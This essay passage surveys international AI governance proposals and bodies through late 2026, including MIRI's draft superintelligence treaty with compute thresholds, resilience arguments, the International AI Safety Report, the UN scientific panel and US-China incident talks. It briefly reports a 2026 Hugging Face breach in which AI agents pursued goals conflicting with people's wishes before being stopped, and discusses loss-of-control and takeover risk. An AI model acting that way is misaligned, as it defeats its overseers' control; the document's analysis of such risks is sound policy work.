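Parts of this approach already exist in law and company policy. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing risks as their models improve. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

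### A draft treaty for a halt

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian organization where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty to stop anyone building an AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI systems.

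The ban depends on tracking chips. Governments would locate existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and keep any large group of them in monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows what this limit would achieve. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban in about two years:

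10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 625,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 62.5 million seconds ≈ 2 years

A small hidden group of chips could carry out a run that needs approval, but would take a long time to complete a forbidden one. Better training methods would weaken this protection. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ does now. Scher and colleagues therefore propose letting the coalition change the thresholds and restricting research that makes training more efficient. Verifying the research restrictions would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, because research leaves much less for inspectors to find than a building full of chips does.

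Miotti and Wasil (2023) had already described an adjustable threshold in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, they proposed that governments meet at least once a year to review the cap.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and benefits from AI, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify all this, even if most experts expected things to go well. They add that people worried about unemployment or war could support a halt without fearing AI takeover, much as people supported the ABM Treaty for different reasons.

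Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. Disagreement among experts would therefore keep the ban in force, whereas people who want to wait for proof of danger treat disagreement as a reason to do nothing. But governments would still have to agree that the disagreement is alarming enough to justify a ban.

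### The case for resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a normal technology, would prioritize resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could strengthen computer networks, screen orders for dangerous DNA and detect attacks sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that halting AI development or strictly controlling who may build AI would concentrate power in a few hands and create single points of failure, while resilience would help whether the danger turned out to be large or small.

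Resilience also requires little bargaining between countries. A country that protects its power grid benefits even if no other country does the same, so it needs neither a treaty nor inspectors. Governments could still sign agreements to share information about software flaws or help one another after an attack.

But people who fear a permanent loss of control think resilience doesn't address their main concern, because nobody can recover from extinction. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as one layer among several, needed because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. Relying on resilience alone makes sense only for someone confident that people could regain control after a failure.

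### Two attempts at shared findings

The ozone treaties had expert panels whose reviews directly informed decisions about the limits. Two international bodies now assess AI, but neither informs a treaty in this way.

World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, including China, the European Union and the UN. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the 2026 edition. The advisers gave only technical comments, and the writers had full control of the text. The report makes no policy recommendations.

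The contributors disagreed about AI danger. The writers included Kapoor, and the senior advisers included Narayanan, Dietterich, Hinton and Russell. They wrote that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", with some experts finding human extinction plausible and others arguing that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. They traced the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. They did not try to average these views into one probability.

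Experts agreed more about existing systems. At the time, AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, so the report concluded that they could not cause a permanent loss of control. It also found that the relevant abilities were improving, and warned that preparing for the risk might take a long time, though nobody knew how likely it was.

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 to study non-military AI. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals, and the UN can't review or approve their findings. Their annual reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, says that the scientists on such a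 body need freedom from political pressure, but that governments will ignore an assessment that takes no account of political realities.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its July *Preliminary Report* that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

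The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face breach was more specific. In the accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that the three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory. The conditions are a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. They closely match those in the February report, whose evidence of the relevant behaviour came mainly from experiments. The two accounts are compatible because people stopped the agents in 2026, while the February report was about a loss of control that would be impossible to reverse, or reversible only at extreme cost.

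The panel gave no probability or date for such an outcome. It also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable. This is a sensible way to report a disputed risk. However, the two bodies are less independent of each other than they look, because Bengio leads or helps to lead both. He has publicly called for strict controls on AI, and a government that distrusts him could dismiss both bodies, even though the contributors include some of his critics.

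### What exists in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the development of the most advanced AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that day. The convention is binding and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security.

UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and plan to meet again in New York in May 2027. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* discusses these meetings alongside a G7 summit to which leaders invited the heads of AI companies.

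The United States and China have made the most progress with each other on incidents. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits by November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' nearly identical sentences about the channel, neither of which defines an incident. The White House wrote "SI incidents", using "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents".

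On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped to work with China on a way to notify each other of risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). He expected to discuss both at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Six days later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The arrangement the two governments have announced requires no limits, like the Vienna Convention, but it lacks that treaty's procedure for adding them.

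President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and no other government took part. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described its commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The commitments are voluntary, though the administration was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

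The accord gives China no right to see an audit and no assurance that an American company will slow down, but it could make a later agreement easier to keep. If the auditors have to report serious incidents to Washington, American officials will have information about them to send through the channel to Beijing.
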